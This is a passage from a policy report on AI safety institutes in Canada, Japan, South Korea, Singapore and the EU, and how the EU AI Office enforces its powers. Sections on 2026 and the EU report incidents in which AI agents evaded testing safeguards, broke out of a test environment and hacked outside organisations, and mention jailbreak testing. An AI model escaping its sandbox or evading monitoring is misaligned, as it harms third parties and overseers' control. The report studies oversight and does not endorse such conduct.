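The Network's technical work became more concrete after the renaming. In February 2026 its members published eight points of agreement on how to test AI systems. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide what a test is for before designing it and should report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five questions the members had not agreed on.

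Three members then took one of those questions each. When the Network met in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine-learning conference, it had papers from the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes:

- Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system, including the software around the model, in conditions close to real use.
- Canada's argued that testers should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards.
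- France's advised testers with little money or computing power to start from the decision that a test will inform, and to run cheap tests first to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile.

By then the Network had also finished its first best-practice guide for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as covering the choice of benchmarks, ways to make different testers' results comparable, and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who does elicitation badly will underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

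The guide builds on draft American guidance, and testers in Singapore or Ottawa could keep using both documents if the US centre closed, which makes them useful protection against a withdrawal shock. Neither would help much in a gatekeeping shock, because testers would still need access to the model.

Some cooperation now happens without Britain or the United States. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* that the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. This is a modest start, but such direct contacts would survive if the Network broke up.

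### Back towards safety in 2026

Concern about misuse revived first. In an October 2025 interview for *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025), the head of South Korea's institute, Kim Myuhng-joo, already described a general shift in focus from hypothetical threats to malicious use. *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (Jiang, 2026) reports that European and American experts at the February 2026 conference shared a heightened concern about criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups using advanced AI.

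The G7 summit at Evian, France, in June 2026 was more mixed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders, a first for the G7. According to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, the lunch was titled "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption". In their economic statement, the leaders asked finance ministers and central banks to look into the risks of frontier models, and their cyber experts to share more information. Bitter adds that they agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models.

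Part of this renewed concern was about losing access to American models. Three days before the summit opened, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders therefore also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give other countries access to advanced American models.

A clearer turn came in September, after AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission cited these incidents in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and asked for mandatory testing before launch, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and help verify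 compliance. Four days later the number of countries had reached 26, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

Germany's chancellor was among the first to sign, although in 2023 an earlier German government opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. France followed in November, when President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

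The Paris Call names loss of control among the risks to be managed and gives the Network a role in making test results comparable. Its signatories also promise to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, the results will remain available even if one of the governments later stops publishing.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed too. They agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which adds little to what they already do. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak. The declaration sets no common limit on acceptable risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

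Eight of the Network's ten members are on the first list of the September call or on the Dutch list for November. The exceptions are South Korea, which may have joined the September call later, and the United States. Outside the Network, Norway signed both and has made frontier AI safety its priority for 2027, when it will chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

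The US government also became more worried during the same months, but it responded differently. In June it gave intelligence and security agencies a classified testing process, and in September it agreed voluntary commitments with American companies. A US government that takes AI risks more seriously may also be quicker to restrict other countries' access to American models, so a shared turn towards safety can still lead to a gatekeeping shock.

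### Why the record yields no reliable correlation

This history is weak evidence for the value of r in the formula for spreading risk across countries. The Network's ten members give 45 pairs of governments to compare, but they all experienced the same release of ChatGPT, the same US election and the same security incidents. Adding countries gives more detail about how governments responded to those few events, but almost no information about how often such events happen.

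Only more years of data would help, and only four are available. Suppose someone scored two governments' support for safety work in each year from 2023 to 2026 and found a correlation of 0.5. The usual way to calculate a margin of error for a correlation r is to convert it with the function z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which gives 0.55 here. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of observations. With four years, the standard error is 1, so the 95% interval for z runs from about −1.41 to 2.51. This corresponds to a correlation anywhere from −0.89 to 0.99.

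With 30 years of scores, the interval would still run from 0.17 to 0.73. Five countries would amount to about 3 effective jurisdictions at the low end of that range and about 1.3 at the high end. The true interval is probably wider, because the method assumes that each year is independent of the last, and governments usually carry over from one year to the next.

Rare shocks are harder still to measure. The worked example assumed a 10% chance, per term of government, that a common-cause shock destroys capacity in all five countries. Safety institutes have existed for about three years, which is less than one full term in many democracies. The chance of seeing no such shock in a single term is 90% if the assumption is right and 100% if such shocks are impossible, so the institutes' survival so far is very weak evidence against the 10% figure.

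The answer also depends on the measure used, and counting words is an especially poor one. The leaders' economic statement from Evian uses the word "safety" only in "social safety nets", yet it covers risks from frontier models that their 2025 statement on AI left out. Kim's institute was expecting sharply higher funding for 2026 while he was describing the move away from hypothetical threats. The same caution applies to the good news of autumn 2026, because signing the Paris Call doesn't fund any testers.

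Wording matters when it changes what staff may work on, as it did when UK AISI dropped bias from its remit. But finding out whether the institutes' capacity rises and falls together would require yearly records of each one's budget, technical staff and number of unreleased models tested. Estimating a correlation would take many years of data, but the figures could show much sooner which institutes had kept working through the political changes of 2025.

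## Institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore after 2025

Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore set up safety institutes in 2024, and all four kept the word "safety" in their names after the American and British institutes dropped it. Keeping a name is easy, so it is weak evidence of whether these institutes could do any of the work that stops in Washington.

An institute has made up for the US centre's reduced work if its resources grew after early 2025, its government had not already planned that growth, and it began work that the US centre had dropped. Growth planned in 2024 would have happened anyway. The US centre stopped publishing reports on new American models and removed watermarking from its list of tasks.

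### Canada

The Canadian government set aside C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, seven months before the US election. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) gives that sum as the initial budget for five years, or C$10 million a year, which is somewhat less than the US$10 million that Congress gives the US centre. The institute is an office in the federal innovation department and has no statute of its own. When it opened in November 2024, The Logic reported that officials had not decided whether to ask for access to models before release.

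Other bodies do most of the institute's research. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, awards grants to academics, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, lists ten short CIFAR projects, two longer ones and 13 at the National Research Council. One of the longer projects deals with synthetic content in the justice system, and the other with AI models that handle minority dialects badly. The council's projects include deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. This makes the institute look more like a small research council than like UK AISI, whose own staff test models.

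Canada's closest partner is Britain. In July 2025, Canada announced that it would help fund UK AISI's Alignment Project (Government of Canada, 2025). It contributed C$1 million, about 3% of the C$29 million total reported in BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Staff exchanges would build the kind of contacts that helped German academics escape, but neither government has committed to them. Sensitive reports will travel through the channels of Five Eyes,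 an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States.

Canada's national AI strategy brought the institute more money in June 2026. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reports C$50 million but gives no period. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* describes the money as paying for an expansion, so it is probably additional to the original C$50 million. If it also covers five years, the yearly budget will double. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) says the institute will use its expanded capabilities to conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". The US centre stopped conducting such evaluations of American models that same month.

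Canada has also kept working on synthetic content. It and Australia lead the Network's research on the subject and published a research agenda in July 2025, a month after the US centre left watermarking out of its new task list. The Canadian institute's website (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*) still lists impersonation and fraud among the risks the institute studies, along with systems that may "hinder human oversight". Its mandate therefore remains broader than that of the US centre, which narrowed to security.

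The institute also has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, on safety research and testing. Cohere's models are less capable than the best American ones, but the US government would find it much harder to block the institute's access to them than to block its access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### Japan

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a government IT agency. The institute is partly a committee of twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations, including the research institute RIKEN (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Its coordinating role is therefore mostly domestic, though it has also led the Network's work on joint testing.

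In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan from April for strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute, the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or test models itself. The institute instead relied on the national laboratories' results or hired companies such as NEC, and published the work under its own name. It had not checked models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had produced only guides for companies.

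The Japan AI Safety Institute gives a more favorable account of its work in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), which lists guides to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), data quality and AI incidents, along with a handbook for companies' chief AI officers. In September 2025 the institute also released an open-source tool and dataset for safety evaluations, apparently the tool that the Cabinet Office says contractors built. Buying tools from contractors makes little difference to foreign testers who want to use them, but it makes an institute a much weaker hedge, because the institute doesn't acquire the experienced staff who could replace a lost American team.

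The government then increased the institute's supplementary budget 23-fold, from ¥380 million in fiscal 2024 to ¥8.8 billion in fiscal 2025. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate of ¥150 to the dollar, that is about $59 million, or nearly six times the US centre's basic annual budget. But it is a one-off sum, and part of it pays a national laboratory for research on robots that work with people. The ordinary budget request for fiscal 2026, summarised in the Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, includes only about ¥680 million for the institute and its partners to work on the security of AI agents.

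On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff at Japan's AI Safety Institute, as many as Britain's institute has. The Japanese institute had 31, including people on loan from other bodies. On the same day, a committee of the ruling party urged the government to reach 60 quickly and to let the institute pay more than civil service salaries. The April plan would expand the institute to 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but it gives no date for reaching 200.

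Some of the new staff will do work other than testing. The Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. Three would run the organisation, one would deal with foreign institutes, five would work on guidelines for sectors such as healthcare and finance, one would survey how people use AI, and three would work on AI security and defence. The institute was separately hiring researchers, but its annual report says that limits on civil servants' pay make this difficult, and that having so many parent bodies slows it down.

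The institute will first build a test environment and later use it to check whether models can help make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), from the industry ministry (METI), sets modest targets for the ministry's share of the money: one guide and one tool for AI agents, three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems.

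There is little sign that Japan expanded because the United States had retreated. METI describes the US centre as growing fast so that it can analyse high-risk models, and says Japan must catch up. Its stated aim is to make companies confident enough to invest more in AI. Japanese officials seem to have seen Washington as a competitor to match. By July 2026, national policy also included a wish for independence. The Cabinet Office says in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) that the country must avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company, but that passage is about the AI systems Japan uses, not who tests them.

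### South Korea

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 and has the strongest legal basis of the four. The AI Basic Act, which parliament passed a month later, calls for an institute to research AI risks and cooperate on safety. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) explains that the law took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires safety measures for systems above a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law gives the government little leverage over large developers because the highest fine is about $20,000 and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

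A legal mandate does not guarantee that an institute will have enough staff. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, apparently from mid-2025, counts 14 staff at South Korea's institute, which was originally planned to have at least 30. Those 14 were responsible for evaluation, policy research, technology development, standards and international cooperation.

The institute's head, Kim Myuhng-joo, told Yoo that he would use the larger 2026 budget to expand testing and work more closely with companies such as Scale AI, an American data firm. In May 2026 his institute and the science ministry met Anthropic. The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026) reports that the ministry asked for information about security flaws and was considering joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security initiative around Mythos, with the institute at the centre.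 Anthropic could refuse these requests.

The same article calls the body the "Artificial Intelligence Security Institute", which is probably just a translation and not a sign that Seoul had copied London. According to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), Kim appeared four days later as head of the Korea AI Safety Institute at an event with UK AISI. There he announced a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report that adds 26 cases from Korean companies, universities and public bodies.

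The Basic Act excludes defence and national security uses of AI, which a separate group led by the intelligence service coordinates. CSIS sees this as a weakness and proposes a new body for security threats. It may be an advantage for other countries, because a civilian institute without intelligence work has fewer reasons to classify its results. However, such an institute will also learn less about the most dangerous attacks.

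### Singapore and the joint tests

Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, which opened in June 2022, became Singapore's AI safety institute in May 2024 with funding of S$10 million a year, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The institute works with the government's media and communications agency. Japan's Cabinet Office groups it with the Canadian and Korean institutes, which rely on open-source tools and outside researchers, while Britain and the United States build teams of testers inside government.

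Singapore has contributed mainly by running joint tests with other countries. The Network has held three of these. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out common methods on one of Meta's Llama models. Singapore led the second, on languages, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. The third, published that July, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

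The language exercise is the best example of what these institutes can do. It covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Canada contributed the work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, which many of its residents speak at home.

The testers began with prompts that a safe model should refuse or handle carefully. The five categories were privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to the models. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people also reviewed the answers.

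The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. They were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The automated judge was also less reliable in some languages than in others, so trusting it everywhere would have led to wrong conclusions about safety. A literally translated prompt could also fail to test the intended harm, because what counts as a scam or an insult depends on the country. The testers recommended adapting prompts to local culture and giving human reviewers clearer instructions.

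One strength of this exercise is that no government could have stopped it by withholding the models, because both are open-weight. But neither model was at the frontier, and the exercise measured how often models refused dangerous requests, not how much damage they could do, so it doesn't replace UK AISI's hacking tests.

The testing exercise is also not good evidence that Singapore stepped in for the United States, even though the listed participants were all the Network's other members. The absence of the United States looks like a response to the new administration, but Singapore must have started the work while President Biden was still in power. The results came out about three weeks after President Trump took office, which is too little time to translate 6,000 prompts into ten languages and test them.

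In April 2025 Singapore also used its good relations with both Washington and Beijing to bring together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from leading American AI companies and Chinese universities. Their conclusions became the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May. The Consensus divides research into assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after release, so that each layer can catch what the one before it missed. The organisers chose subjects on which rivals gain from cooperation, such as how to measure dangerous capabilities.

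The Consensus gives nobody money or access. Its value lies in keeping researchers in contact when their governments are not.

### Australia and India

Australia was a founding member of the Network but did not announce its own institute until November 2025, with about A$30 million in initial funding. Its officials had already worked with Canada on synthetic content, and the two countries have an agreement on AI safety. QOSHE's opinion article *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (May 2026) argues for a budget of up to A$100 million a year, which would bring Australia's funding close to Britain's. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that distributes projects among universities and other partners. India hosted the AI summit in February 2026 but remains outside the Network.

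### Which institutes took up the slack

The table gives the figures for the four older institutes and their results on the three parts of the test. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| | Canada | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2024 | February 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024 |
| Legal basis | Office in a ministry | Part of a government agency | AI Basic Act | University centre |
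| Funding set before 2025 | C$50m over five years | ¥380m | – | S$10m a year |
| Funding set later | C$50m (June 2026) | ¥8.8bn, plus ¥680m requested | "Sharply increased" for 2026 | – |
| Staff | – | 31 in April 2026; 60 planned for fiscal 2026 | 14 in mid-2025; at least 30 planned | – |
| Did resources rise after early 2025? | Probably | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Was the rise planned earlier? | No | No | Partly | – |
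| Did it begin work the US centre had dropped? | Promised | Planned | No | No |

None of the four institutes passes the whole test. Canada comes closest because it has promised public evaluations and continued its work on synthetic content. However, it started the synthetic content work before the US centre changed course. Japan has by far the biggest increase and plans to test frontier models, but according to its government, it could not do so in spring 2026. Some of South Korea's growth only brings its institute up to the size planned in 2024.

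The growth of these institutes adds capacity whatever its cause. But the governments seem to have expanded them in response to more powerful models, industrial policy and the British example, rather than because Washington pulled back. A further American withdrawal therefore might not lead to any extra spending abroad.

### Size, access and languages

The US centre is small, which weakens the reasonable objection that these institutes are too small to replace it. The Japanese institute has about 60 people, according to its annual report. Canada's original budget and Singapore's total about US$15 million a year, as much as the US centre has this year, including a loan. If money were the only obstacle, a few middle powers could replace the US centre fairly easily.

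Access to models is a bigger obstacle. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive visited the prime minister. They agreed to share information and good practice on evaluations, develop tools for measuring risks and exchange views on future technology. Yet six months later UK AISI was the only foreign government body to get Mythos for safety testing, so the memorandum had not given Japan's institute access to a dangerous model. The ruling party's committee wants developers to ask the institute to test their models before release, but developers will have no reason to do so until its testers are good enough to find something the company missed.

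Experience is almost as hard to replace, because a team of 14 or 31 people with many other duties can't quickly match the US centre's experts. Japan is at least creating new posts, but it will struggle to attract displaced American or British testers while civil service rules hold down pay.

The case for these institutes is stronger where they do work that the US centre did little of. Safeguards that are effective in English can fail in languages such as Telugu, which attackers in any country can use, so English-speaking countries also benefit from tests in other languages. Japan has working groups of more than 30 organisations on subjects such as robotics and healthcare, where it knows the industry better than most. This work adds to the world's safety capacity and would survive the closure of the US centre, but it would not show what the next American model can do.

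A British withdrawal might hurt these institutes more than an American one. Canada works closely with UK AISI on frontier risks, Japan wants its institute to match UK AISI's present size, and Britain coordinates the Network. Japan and South Korea's October 2026 workshop and Canada's agreement with Australia are useful because neither depends on Britain or the United States.

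## The European Union and its member states

The institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore can test an American frontier model only if its developer agrees. The European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, can legally demand access and fine a developer that refuses. But by early December 2026, four months after these powers took effect, there was no public sign that it had used them to test a model.

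### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's powers come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act sets duties for all developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold.

Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks they pose. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, quotes the Commission's list of these risks, which includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control.

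The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2027, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. For the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties, using the powers that Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out:

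- It can require documents, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data.
- If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it.
- It can require the developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A developer can end a case early by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

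The EU's rules on access go much further than anything a safety institute can ask for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, up to all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the testers. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

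It is less clear whether the powers cover models still in development. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the AI Act has a research exemption, and according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers say it puts testing out of the Act's reach. If they are right, the AI Office has no legal equivalent of the pre-release access that UK AISI gets by agreement.

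The powers also depend on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. If a company keeps its best model for a few American customers, or Washington orders it to, a threat to exclude the model from the European market achieves little. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, the Commission could only ask for access, and it isn't obvious that the powers that took effect in August would have changed the outcome. The AI Act is therefore a better hedge against an American withdrawal than against a gatekeeping shock.

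### The Code of Practice

The duties in the AI Act are broad, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice that gives developers a concrete way to meet them. The code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph.

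Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The European Commission's list later had 28 names, and a newer copy has 21. The drop matters less than it seems because the eight organisations that were removed are little known. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral are on both lists.

The refusals matter more. Meta rejected the whole Code. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant here. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, as TechInformed pointed out, and none of the best-known Chinese developers is on the later ones. All these companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe. But Chinese open-weight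 models are the most likely fallback for a European tester who loses access to American ones, and the Code doesn't help the AI Office with them.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, raises a deeper problem: developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. A company could answer every question from EU regulators truthfully and still pass only because it had set itself an easy test. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would expose these choices without dictating them. The taxonomy seems worth having, but someone would still need to check whether the choices were good, and the AI Office needs its own testers to do that.

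### Staff and outside experts

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the AI Office has 145 staff in six teams. The safety team has 38 people and the regulation and compliance team has 34. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. By either figure, the team is larger than Japan's institute was in April 2026 but about a third the size of UK AISI's technical staff.

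The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. McNeil describes the expansion as under way, but Soares reports that it depends on the EU's 2027 budget, so it is safer to count the posts as only planned. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

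The law does little to protect the AI Office's funding. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, EU legislators ask the Commission to give the office adequate staff, money and technical resources, including enough permanent experts. But the request specifies no amount and leaves the normal budget procedure unchanged, so European governments could underfund the office without changing its mandate.

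Outside experts could fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel. It must first consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer under evaluation can object to the choice.

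These safeguards are sensible but will be awkward to apply. Christoph notes that very few people outside the companies are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Many of these evaluators learned by working with the developers, often in Berkeley or London. The stricter the Commission is about independence, the fewer experienced testers it will have. If it is lenient, it will rely partly on American organisations, which a hostile government in Washington could also pressure.

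### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office started quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The AI Office also opened a complaints tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

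The EU already had a serious case to look into. In July an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

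Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin adds that the companies had handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission went back to both companies in November to ask how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models really are becoming harder to monitor.

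| Power | Began | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | 2 August 2026 | First sent on 24 August; further questions in November |
| Evaluations and access to models | 2 August 2026; detailed rules from 10 August | None |
| Orders to reduce a risk, or to withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 | None, though a spokesman has mentioned recalls |
| Fines | 2 August 2026 | None |

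Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) adds that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, since nobody had yet examined a model under the Act.

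EU enforcement usually escalates slowly, and it can still work. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's duties taking effect in August 2023. It fined nobody in the first year, but some platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw that it was asking questions. However, the team enforcing that law was larger than the AI Act's and had years of experience in competition cases.

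Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November several groups, including Pour Demain and CeSIA, wrote to EU leaders asking for the remaining steps, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also asked for the capacity to check what companies report about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies themselves declare. The AI Office can't verify a company's answers just by asking it questions.

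### The delay of 2026 and American pressure

The EU has already changed the AI Act once. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made its decision on 29 June, according to the EU's official text. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the main deadline they postponed.

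That deadline applied to stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment. The rules for them will now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028, one year late. The Commission had wanted the delay to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the final version sets fixed dates. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff in AI and gave existing image and text generators four more months to add machine-readable marks.

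The amendments left alone the powers over general-purpose models, the part of the law that mattered for safety research, and those powers began on time. The amendments also made the law stricter in some respects by banning "nudification" tools and putting the AI Office in charge of AI inside very large online platforms and products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. This extra work may hurt frontier safety if it takes up staff who would otherwise evaluate models.

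The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would be the contact point for enforcement, Yicai reports, citing a European Parliament briefing. Governments' delay in applying the law thus became a reason to postpone it. Having a statute doesn't prevent this kind of weakening, which can happen without a political shock.

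American pressure is well documented, but its effect on the AI Act is not. In August 2025 the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Omnibus came nine months after his first threats of tariffs over digital rules, so those threats may have contributed to it. But European industry was asking for the same thing. When Kaplan objected to the Code, he could point to a "Stop the Clock" petition from 40 large businesses.

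The EU kept its rules for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and delayed others that burden many European manufacturers. If Washington had dictated the changes, they would probably have weakened the rules for those three companies first. The EU's choice is therefore mild evidence of its independence, but the harder test will come when the Commission first wants to fine an American AI company.

American politics can also move European policy in the other direction. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push for global AI rules after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The EU can set its own rules, but American politics still influences when it presses for global ones.

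### France and the other member states

France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, is the main national body in the EU that resembles a safety institute. The government created it in January 2025 without separate legal personality. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it jointly, and four existing bodies do the technical work: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of government data experts.

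Building INESIA from four existing organisations gave France experienced engineers without years of recruitment. The arrangement would also be hard to destroy, because closing INESIA would leave all four in place. But the organisations have other duties, and a prime minister could reassign their staff without a vote in parliament. INESIA's best-known contribution to the Network so far is its advice for testers with little money or computing power, which suggests that its staff are aware of its limits.

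Germany has many researchers but less institutional weight. By ETO's count, it has produced slightly more safety articles than Britain, yet neither Germany nor the Netherlands has its own seat in the Network, where France is the only member state with a seat alongside the Commission. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, studies attacks on AI systems, which is valuable but narrower than the work of UK AISI. In 2023, before the AI Act was final, Spain set up an agency to supervise how companies and public bodies use AI, which requires different skills from testing a frontier model.

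The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so national bodies cannot use the AI Office's strongest powers, but they are still useful as a backup. If the Commission stopped evaluating models for political reasons, testers in Paris would have a separate employer and budget, though they would be without the legal right to demand access. A German institute would add more to this backup than another small institute elsewhere, because Germany already has many researchers.

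### How far a statute protects the work

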